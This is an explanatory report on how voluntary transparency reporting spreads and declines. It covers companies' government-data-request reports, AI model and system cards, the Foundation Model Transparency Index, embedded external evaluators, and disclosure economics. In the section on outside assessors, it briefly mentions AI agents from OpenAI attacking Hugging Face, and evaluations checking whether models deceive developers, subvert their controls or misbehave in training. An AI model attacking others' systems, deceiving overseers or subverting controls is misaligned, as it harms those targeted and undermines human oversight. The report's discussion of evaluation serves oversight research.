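The largest losses Nextgov found came from mergers and sales, where a voluntary promise to publish reports is easily lost because the buyer never made it. Time Warner Cable, an American cable company with about 15 million customers, had published reports for roughly two years when Charter Communications bought it in 2016. Charter did not publish reports, and it removed Time Warner Cable's old ones from its website. When Verizon sold about 2.2 million broadband accounts to Frontier Communications that year, those customers also moved to a company that did not publish reports.

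eBay stopped without a change of owner. Its last report appears to have been in 2013, and the company did not answer Nextgov's questions about it. Copies of eBay's and Time Warner Cable's reports survived on the website of the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, whose own last report covered 2015. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, blamed "just lack of time". Compiling the figures takes staff, and a small organisation may not have any to spare even when it supports the idea.

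X, formerly Twitter, was one of the first two companies to report. After Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, it published no full voluntary report until September 2024, only a short blog post with some figures for the first half of 2022. ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover* reported that the September 2024 report covered the first half of that year.

Around the same time, X took down older reports. Access Now's *Ten years of tracking transparency* reports that X removed everything published since 2011 under the previous owners, while Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) says X removed "many" of the reports. Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that scores companies on their disclosures, recorded the largest overall decline in its index's history and noted that X had eliminated its human rights team.

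The new report could be compared with earlier periods only because the old reports were available. SiliconANGLE (2024) used the old reports to show that governments made 11,460 requests for information in the first half of 2022 and that Twitter complied with 40.2% of them. The new report listed about 18,000 requests.

### How many companies still report

Despite these cases, most companies in the index kept reporting. When the index was last updated, in November 2024, at least 72 of the 85 companies had data for 2023 or 2024. eBay had resumed by 2021. Apple's *Transparency Report* covers requests up to December 2025, and Adobe (2026) has published a report every year since 2014.

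However, the index probably understates how many companies have stopped reporting. Access Now keeps inactive companies on the list, but Time Warner Cable and the Internet Archive are missing, and eBay's entry gives 2021 as the date of its first report. Mergers and deleted web pages can therefore erase both a company's reports and the record that it stopped publishing them.

Ranking Digital Rights found in 2025 that seven of 14 technology giants published no figures on government demands for user data. One of them, Samsung, published no transparency report at all.

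Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) assessed 12 telecommunications companies and found that nine had improved overall since 2022, but that the group as a whole had become less open about network shutdowns and censorship demands. Six reported annually on demands for user data, according to Ndiwalana. Two belonged to the Global Network Initiative, down from four, after MTN and Vodafone left.

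### What revived reporting

Public pressure led some companies to start publishing reports. In 2019 Nextgov criticised TikTok for publishing no report while journalists were asking whether the app suppressed videos about protests in Hong Kong. TikTok released its first report that December. In April 2020, as the pandemic moved meetings onto Zoom, the company promised more transparency after a letter from Access Now and pressure from policymakers. It released its first report that December. Both companies were growing quickly and under intense scrutiny at the time, so neither case shows that a letter or an article would be enough on its own.

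The EU's Digital Services Act has had a larger effect because it made some reporting compulsory. Since February 2024, it has required online services that carry or store other people's content to report at least once a year on how they moderate it (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*). Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must report every six months, and the first of them did so in autumn 2023. The reports must include the number of orders received from national authorities.

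X has reported more regularly when the law requires it. It published its first DSA report in November 2023, during the gap in its voluntary reporting, and has published one roughly every six months since, most recently in August 2026.

Access Now's transparency reporting index, which leaves out DSA reports, lists no company that started voluntary reporting in 2022 or 2023 and only one in 2024. The boost to transparency reporting that Access Now credits to the DSA was therefore mainly in compulsory reports. The DSA is about content moderation, and most government requests for user data fall outside it.

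Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts only 50 orders for user data from EU authorities in the first half of 2025, 44 of them from Germany. It refers readers to Google's voluntary report for other requests. Google could probably stop publishing the voluntary report without breaking the DSA.

The compulsory reports also had quality problems. Companies used different formats and categories until the Commission imposed a common template, and the first reports to use it appeared in February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked those of the eight largest social media platforms against a public EU database in which platforms must log each moderation decision. The two sources should have agreed, but:

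- LinkedIn reported about 4 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database contained about 150,000.
- X reported 388,095 actions following notices of illegal content from users and others, while the database contained none that could be matched to them.
- YouTube's data file gave a link to a PDF where it should have given the number of users.

All eight platforms had problems of some kind. The law had not made their figures reliable, but it had created a separate database that outsiders could use to check them. Readers of a voluntary report on user data have no such database and mostly have to trust the company's count.

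### What the reports achieved

The reports have given the public a long record of government demands that would otherwise be hard to assemble. Researchers used more than 250 reports from fifteen companies, covering 2010 to 2022, to document nearly eleven million US requests and affected users. They found that requests had risen by an average of 759%. Proton, which sells private email, reached a similar figure, 770% over a decade, according to The Star's *US government requests for social media user data are soaring* (2026). Proton counted more than 3.5 million accounts whose data companies had shared with the US government, or 6.7 million including foreign intelligence requests.

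Proton benefits commercially from worry about surveillance. Both estimates also rely on companies' own reports, so they don't independently confirm each other. Part of the rise must come from growth in these services' user numbers. Even so, the upward trend is hard to dispute, and nobody could have measured it without the reports.

Some companies changed their practices as well as their reports. After sharp criticism, Verizon began to state in its reports that it would notify users of requests for their data unless the law prevented it. Google fought for years for permission to publish National Security Letters, secret FBI demands for customer information, and released the first ones in December 2016, according to Google's *A new look for our Transparency Report*.

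It is much less clear whether the reports restrained governments, as Google had hoped in 2010. Requests kept rising, though they might have risen faster without the reports. Ballard and Parsons judged the quality of companies' reports but left open whether good reports had made companies or governments more accountable.

The OECD's *Transparency reporting* concluded that companies' reports had limited informative value, were hard to compare and could not reliably show how far governments gained access to personal data. Comparison is hard partly because companies count different things. Telus, a Canadian company, acknowledges that its number of requests does not represent the number of customers affected, so its total can't sensibly be compared with another company's count of accounts. British law also leaves a gap in the reports by barring companies from publishing statistics on interception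 warrants.

Reports also miss demands that governments make informally. Ndiwalana found that none of the 12 telecommunications companies assessed in 2026 disclosed censorship demands received through unofficial channels. Even a company with a good reporting record may not tell the public what matters most. Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state, has data in the index for every year from 2014 to 2023 and remains in the Global Network Initiative. In 2026, in response to legal action, it admitted giving Myanmar's military junta call logs and location data for suspected political opponents after the 2021 coup. Activists say these disclosures led to arrests and executions.

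## What AI developers disclose about their models

AI developers also publish voluntary reports, mostly about their own products. They usually release a model card or system card with each new model, describing what the model can do, how they tested it and which risks the tests revealed. These documents have become much longer since 2019, but most large developers now leave out basic facts about how they built the model.

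### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a page or two on a model's intended uses, its training data and its accuracy for different groups of people. A single accuracy figure would not reveal, for example, if a program for detecting smiles in photographs worked well on young men and badly on older women.

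A product such as ChatGPT combines a model with filters, standing instructions and rules for users, so some developers began to document the whole system. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a system card for its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and another for its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Google's model cards and Anthropic's system cards now cover much the same subjects.

Developers disclosed less about how they had made their models while writing more about risks. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), the sources of its training text, and the amount of computation used in training. By 2023 OpenAI was selling subscriptions and had serious competitors, and its report on GPT-4 omitted all of these facts, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Google published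 the size of its PaLM model in 2022 but withheld the size of PaLM 2 a year later.

Outsiders can use details of the training data to check whether a developer copied someone's books, or whether the data included questions from a test the model later passed. The amount of compute helps them estimate how much energy training used and, very roughly, how capable the model might be.

### A hundred questions for each company

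In October 2023 researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much developers disclose. A foundation model is a large model that can be used to build many products. The researchers ask 100 questions about each company and its main model and award a point for each adequate disclosure.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the questions cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One question is whether the company discloses how much compute it used for training. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs answered that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations.

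The researchers have published three editions. These are the scores of the nine companies that appeared in both of the last two, with the average for every company in each edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
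| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 (of 10) | 58 (of 14) | 41 (of 13) |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data, and the only one to let outside parties such as auditors see the data. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about their models' energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

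Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model itself, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) on the website of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). This category includes the model's size and basic design, which OpenAI and Google used to publish voluntarily.

### How much of the decline is real

The average fell from 58 to 41, but the 2024 figure of 58 was high partly because of how the researchers collected their information. For the first edition, they searched for what companies had already published. For the second, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions, which explains much of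 the 21-point rise from the first edition.

Some of these points were easy to earn. Several companies, for instance, clarified that they had used no human labour to create training data. Others disclosed their compute and hardware for the first time, which did benefit the public. But the companies disclosed this information because a group of academics asked them to, and they could decline if asked again.

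In 2024, 14 companies filed reports, or 74% of those the researchers contacted. In 2025, only seven did, or 30%. The percentage fell partly because the researchers contacted more companies in 2025, including Chinese ones, but the number of reports also halved. Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer, filed in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers compiled reports for them and four other companies from public sources, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

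The set of companies also changed between editions. Five companies from 2024, including that year's leader, dropped out; they had averaged 63. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. The nine companies in both editions fell from an average of 55 to 49, so the change of companies accounts for about 11 points of the 17-point fall in the overall average.

Even the remaining six points are hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the questions. They now ask each company to name its five largest sources of each kind of training data, and to say whether it measures how much that data overlaps with the tests it reports. No company answered the question about overlap adequately. The researchers also added a category of seven questions on monitoring a model after release. A company that disclosed as much as it did in 2024 could therefore have lost points.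 The harder questions could easily explain why the scores of Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by between two and six points.

They are less likely to explain Meta's fall of 29 points. Meta filed its own report in both years, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) confirms the second filing, so the fall wasn't due to a lack of cooperation with the researchers. Meta had published less, and released no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time. OpenAI also filed in both years, and its score fell by 14 points. Mistral's fell by 37, and it is harder to tell how much of that came from harder questions, less disclosure or the missing report, although a company that stops answering has, in a sense, become less transparent.

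AI21 Labs is the clearest example of a company reversing its disclosures, because the question hardly changed. It published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but disclosed none of them in 2025. It still scored 66 in 2025, far above its 25 in 2023, so a company can withdraw important figures while disclosing more overall.

After these checks, a real decline remains, but it is much smaller than 17 points, and a few companies account for most of it. IBM and Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, improved a lot under the harder questions. The six companies in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, which suggests that on the whole they were still more open in 2025 than in 2023. But AI21 Labs and Amazon produced most of that gain, while Meta fell from first of the six to last and OpenAI from second to fifth. The December 2025 edition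 is the latest, so nobody has scored the models of 2026 in the same way.

### Late and missing cards

The timing of a model card matters too, because people need to know about a model's risks as soon as they can use it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It had promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing. Stanford HAI notes that the delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google was keeping its public commitments.

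Google said that the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. OpenAI's reason is better than Google's, since a model that adds no new abilities probably adds few new dangers, while calling Gemini experimental did nothing to protect the people already using it. But in both cases the developer decided whether a card was due by choosing how to label its own model.

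Other cards from the same period were thorough. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models, published in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages. Anthropic and OpenAI now routinely publish long system cards with major releases, and California and the European Union now require some disclosures about risk by law.

Even a long model card can leave readers unable to check much of what it reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies reported a wide range of tests on their main models but often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. For example, a reader may learn that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests without learning what the requests were.

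Developers have also begun to report on risks across all their models, including ones they use only internally. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automating AI research. METR then issued *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and said it expected Anthropic to change the public version accordingly. In it, METR also said it had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the published report.

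METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It based this partly on a private version of the report and other unpublished data, so readers of the public version would have struggled to reach the same view.

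### Why companies withhold information

Companies usually cite competition or security as their reason for withholding information about their models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Both concerns are reasonable. A rival that knows which mixture of data worked can skip months of failed experiments, and an attacker who knows which safeguards fail could exploit them.

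Lawsuits give companies another reason to keep quiet about training data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had copied. A full list of a developer's sources would let other authors and publishers see whether they had a claim. A company's lawyers understandably worry about this, but the secrecy protects the company and hurts people it may have wronged.

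Wan and colleagues reply that companies in similar positions disclose very different amounts, so disclosure mostly reflects how much each company cares about transparency. IBM and Amazon both sell mainly to businesses, yet IBM scored 95 and Amazon 39. Among the five companies that let anyone download their models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

IBM's disclosure is good evidence that an AI company can disclose widely. It is weaker evidence about the companies building the most capable models, because IBM is not competing to build them and its rivals have less to learn from its methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one.

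The companies' reasons also don't apply to every question. For instance, a competitor or hacker would gain little from reading a developer's policy on protecting whistleblowers.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Companies that won't publish sensitive evidence can let outsiders examine it and publish their conclusions. This idea gained support after AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Outside testers had often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, argued that such tests could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, wanted assessors to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo stood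 to get some of this work, but its point about timing is correct.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such assessors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. But that month Anthropic also declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

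Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what assessors should see or how they should report, and that there was no settled system for paying them. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is a less obvious choice of critic than a nonprofit.

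Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six assessors have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour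 such as deception, as it explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ most over conversations with staff:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved |
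| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model designs | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible critics, but he concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's pledge and thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

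Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that there were no standards for such assessments yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they could ask to speak to other employees. That may be enough, but an employee with bad news about a project will probably speak less freely if the company knows about the conversation.

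### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much a developer's right to redact can limit what an outside assessment discloses. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and found that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

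For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Reports under the announced terms may therefore be fuller. However, METR had needed to withhold much less in the spring, when it assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies.

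METR was about as open as it could be about the November redactions. It said they removed important evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, much as buyers in the 1980s relied on an Orange Book grade. But those buyers had published criteria for each grade, whereas METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

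The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was too early to talk about auditing AI companies when there were no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. In her view, people cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on judgements whose basis they can't see. This is a strong argument for publishing more evidence, but publishing some evidence about how to speed up AI research could increase the danger.

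In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said Anthropic was still assessing the trade-off. The fear of helping competitors is a better reason to keep the evidence off the internet than to withhold it from a committee that could have agreed to read it in private.

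## Why voluntary reporting spreads and then declines

Several of the largest AI developers publish nothing about the size or design of their models, but customers keep buying their products. According to a well-known argument in economics, these developers should lose customers, who would assume that a silent company had something to hide.

Grossman (1981) made the argument with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A closed box might hold any number of apples up to 100. The seller can state the number, give a vague description or print nothing, but cannot lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true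 number, even when it is low and nobody else sells apples.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman holds back is very bad news, so the salesman discloses everything. This result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman has left something out.

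The same reasoning explains how reporting spreads among many companies. Suppose their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and none of them publishes anything. Readers treat each company as average, at 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing its score. Once those companies have published, the silent ones average 25, and those above 25 have a reason to publish too. The silent group's average then falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst company is silent. Economists call this "unravelling". Each new report makes the companies that are still silent look worse, which may partly explain why so many companies began reporting government data requests within two years of each other.

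Grossman asked what a law requiring sellers to disclose facts would add to a law against lying. Companies oppose such disclosure laws, though they would have little reason to if unravelling worked perfectly, because the laws would then add almost nothing. When Congress considered requiring US lenders to publish where they made home loans, the savings institutions' association objected that this would burden its members and could reveal marketing information to competitors. The Senate passed the bill in 1975 by 47 votes to 45, according to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002).

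### What publishing costs

As the lenders' complaint suggests, the simplest reason unravelling stops early is that publishing is costly. Staff have to compile the figures, lawyers have to check them, and a competitor may learn something useful. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the standard model of costly disclosure. The following illustration adds a weight for how much readers care.

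Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing costs a company *c*. Readers reward a company with an amount *w* for each point of quality they believe it has, perhaps by buying more from it or trusting it more. A company at some quality *t* does equally well whether or not it publishes.

- If this company publishes, it receives *w* times *t* and pays *c*.
- If it stays silent, readers can't distinguish it from the other silent companies, whose quality runs from 0 to *t* and averages half of *t*. It receives *w* times half of *t*.

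The difference between the two rewards is *w* times half of *t*. At the point of indifference this difference equals the cost, *c*, so *t* = 2*c*/*w*. Companies above *t* publish and those below it don't. With a cost of 10, the results are:

| Readers' weight (*w*) | Threshold (*t*) | Companies that publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 100 | None |

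When readers' interest first halves, 20% of all companies stop reporting, and another 40% of all companies stop when it halves again. Interest could therefore fade for years with little effect on the number of reports, and then a similar drop could end most of them. The companies with the weakest results stop first, so the average reported result improves as reporting declines.

A rise in costs has the same effect as a fall in interest. If *w* stays at 1 and the cost goes from 10 to 40, the share that publishes also drops from 80% to 20%. Someone who only counts reports can't tell whether a decline came from readers losing interest or from growing legal concerns about publishing.

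The model also suggests that companies as a group would be better off if they all stopped publishing. Readers' opinion of the average company is 50 whether or not anyone publishes, because any gain for the good companies is offset by a loss for the silent ones. When 80% of companies publish at a cost of 10 each, the group is worse off by an average of 8 per company. No good company wants to stop while the others continue, but if an event gave them all an excuse to pause at once, the pause could be hard to reverse. Smith notes that the public may still benefit from the information, particularly when the "cost" to a company is that its rivals learn from it.

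Nobody has measured *w* for real readers, and real companies don't recalculate every year. Many keep reporting because they did so last year and someone's job includes it. The model is useful for showing the direction of the pressures on companies, but not for predicting how many will stop reporting in a given year.

### Doubt and inattention

A company can also safely stay silent if readers aren't sure that it has anything to disclose. An AI developer that doesn't say how far its training data overlapped with its tests may never have checked. Smith's slides also cover this case, and a second illustration shows that a little doubt is enough. Suppose publishing is free, but one company in sixteen has never measured its quality and can't prove this. If companies that measured theirs and found it below 20 stay silent, readers can't tell them from the ones that don't know. The uninformed companies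 average 50 and raise the average of the silent group to exactly 20, so a company that scored 15 would look worse if it published.

Requiring companies to publish what they know can lead them to find out less. Dranove and Jin's review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) describes models in which sellers respond this way. For example, a drug company that must publish every study of side effects might run fewer of them. The same could happen under any rule that makes AI developers publish the results of their safety tests without requiring them to run the tests.

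The third weakness is that, unlike Grossman's buyer, many people would not think the worst of a missing label. They would not notice it, or would assume the box was about as full as most boxes. Suppose a quarter of readers treat a silent company as average and the rest judge it correctly. Companies below 20 then do better by staying silent, even if publishing is free, because readers rate a silent company at 20 on average: a quarter of 50 (the average for all companies) plus three-quarters of 10 (the average for silent ones).

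Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested voluntary disclosure in an experiment. One player had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and another player had to act without knowing what the first was hiding. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected the other players to do, and on average their expectations were right. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

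The point about feedback probably applies to company reporting too, although a laboratory game is very different from a legal department's decisions. A shopper who buys bad apples finds out the same day, but someone who trusts a company that has stopped reporting government data requests may never learn whether it handed over their messages, so they have little chance to become more suspicious.

Readers outside the laboratory can take very little notice of what is reported. US unions have had to file their finances with the government since 1959 so that members can watch for corruption. According to Fung and colleagues, the Labor Department received 8,000 requests for this information from all sources in 1997, when the law covered about 13 million union members. Most users were academics or business groups. Members had to visit a government reading room or pay by the page for copies, and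 most did not know the files existed.

Dranove and Jin list further conditions for unravelling that often fail. Two of them matter for company reports:

- Readers must agree on what counts as better. Everyone prefers more apples, but a high number of government data requests may only mean that a company has many users, so a company that hides its number doesn't necessarily look bad.
- A company must not fear its own future results. A seller with good figures today may keep quiet because people will expect it to publish next year, when the figures could be worse.

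Companies across an industry can also share a reason to stay silent. Cigarette makers, even those whose cigarettes were less harmful, were all reluctant to discuss long-term harm because the subject put people off smoking altogether. An AI developer whose models are a little less dangerous than its rivals' might hesitate to advertise this for the same reason.

### Who presses for better reports

In the unravelling argument, each reader decides individually what to make of a label. Fung and colleagues looked instead at organised groups and politics. They compared six US disclosure systems to find out why some improved over the decades while others turned into paperwork.

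| What the reports cover | Who pressed for improvement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances (laws of 1933 and 1934) | Large investors and regulators, mostly after scandals | Broader and more accurate, with long delays |
| Home lending (1975) | Community groups and their allies in Congress | Lenders had to add applicants' race, sex and income from 1989 |
| Toxic releases from factories (1986) | Environmental groups and the Clinton administration | The list of chemicals more than doubled |
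| Contents of packaged food (1990) | Health charities, consumer groups and some food makers | Better coverage of allergens, but looser rules for dietary supplements |
| Union finances (1959) | Hardly anyone | Little change in 40 years |
| Hospital errors (proposed in 1999) | An expert panel | The least sustained improvement |

The argument starts from an imbalance that the political scientist James Q. Wilson described. A few companies bear the costs of disclosure and know exactly what those costs are, while the benefits are spread across millions of people who each gain a little and are not organised. A scandal can overcome this imbalance long enough for a law to pass. The public then loses interest while the companies keep paying attention, so one would expect the law to weaken.

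Several of the six systems became stronger instead, usually after a new crisis. In 1934 Congress gave regulators the power to set uniform accounting standards, but companies kept wide discretion over their accounts for almost 40 years. Share prices collapsed around 1970, investors began to leave the market, and a new board with authority to set standards replaced the accountants' own body. Later crises, including the failure of the energy company Enron in 2001, led to more rules.

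A crisis helps most when an organised group already knows what it wants. Community groups had spent years using the lending data to show that banks were avoiding poor neighbourhoods. When many savings institutions failed in the 1980s, Congress wrote a law to rescue and supervise the industry, and the groups got their disclosure requirements into it, even though these had little to do with the cause of the crisis.

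Regulators also read the lending data and considered banks' lending records when deciding whether to approve mergers. In 1989 the Federal Reserve refused one partly on such grounds. In the model, the regulators' power over mergers raised *w* a great deal. Some banks later supported the system because they were good at lending to poorer customers and wanted people to know it.

The reports on toxic releases had a large effect without this kind of penalty. The quantities that factories reported fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, and firms such as Monsanto and 3M announced big reductions soon after the first figures came out. But the factories estimated their own releases, could change their methods without notice, and faced little or no outside checking, so some of the fall may have come from changes in how they made the estimates.

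Governments had created or proposed all six systems, so the findings do not automatically apply to voluntary reports. The imbalance between costs and benefits is much the same under voluntary reporting, but a reluctant company can get out more easily. To escape a legal requirement, it must persuade Congress or a regulator to change the rules, and its opponents can fight back. A company that reports voluntarily can just stop publishing, and often nobody outside finds out until the report fails to appear. Voluntary reporting should therefore weaken sooner once attention fades, and less visibly.

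A legal requirement to report doesn't guarantee compliance. In 2000, the government estimated that 25% of unions failed to file properly each year. Companies that report voluntarily may also value their reputation for openness more than companies that report under protest. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, General Electric and Coca-Cola began counting employees' stock options as an expense before anyone required it, although this lowered their stated profits. But they acted while investors were watching closely, so their example is weak evidence of what companies do ten years after a scandal.

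### Sustainability reports in 2025

Sustainability reports, in which companies describe matters such as their carbon emissions and how they treat their workers, are a good test of these ideas because far more companies publish them. Only 20% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, published one for 2011, according to G&A Institute's *2025 Sustainability Reporting in Focus* (2025). For reports published in 2024, the figure was 99% (G&A Institute, 2025). G&A advises companies on sustainability and benefits when reporting looks normal, but the law firm Orrick also put the figure above 98%.

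The number of reports then fell sharply. *Why Fewer Companies Are Publishing Sustainability Reports in 2025* (2025), by the business think tank The Conference Board, counted 432 reports in the first half of 2025, down from 831 in the same months of 2024. These counts cover the Russell 3000, a much broader index of US companies. The Conference Board called the drop "a strategic recalibration", not a retreat.

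Its researcher Andrew Jones expected most of the missing reports to appear later in the year. He told Trellis that the Trump administration's position on climate and diversity had created new risks, and that companies were waiting to see what their peers did (*Publication of sustainability reports has dropped by half this year*, 2025). Mastercard and Citigroup, both listed as late, published soon after the count came out.

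Orrick's *How Major Corporations Are Changing Their Sustainability Reporting Practices* (2025) found that 26% fewer S&P 500 companies published sustainability reports in the first half of 2025 than in the same period a year earlier. Companies that delayed their reports did so by a month and a half on average, and a few by as much as five months.

The full-year count showed that Jones was right about the largest companies but too hopeful about the rest. Trellis' *Hundreds of companies skipped publishing sustainability reports in 2025* reported that most of the S&P 500 companies had delayed their reports rather than cancelled them. In the Russell 3000, however, the number of reports for the year fell 17%, from 1,739 to 1,444, the first drop in the survey's five years.

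Companies published 399 fewer reports in the first half of 2025 than in the first half of 2024. Subtracting the half-year counts from the yearly ones shows that they published 104 more in the second half than a year earlier. The first-half figure therefore overstated the year's decline, but late reports made up for only about a quarter of the shortfall.

Even the largest companies may have started to disclose less. The *2026 State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure Report* (2026) describes S&P 500 companies as "pulling back" for the first time in the four years it has tracked them.

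The pattern fits the model reasonably well. Trellis named weaker investor pressure and greater legal risk among the reasons small and medium-sized companies might not publish. In the model, these correspond to a lower *w* and a higher *c*. Small companies should stop reporting first, because a report costs them more relative to their size and fewer people read it.

Orrick also found that the companies that published generally kept their reports as complete as before or improved them. The share that followed the Global Reporting Initiative's standards, a widely used set of voluntary rules, rose by 7%. This could mean that the weakest reporters had dropped out. But Orrick's figures stop at the end of June, so it could also mean that the best-organised companies had finished their reports first.

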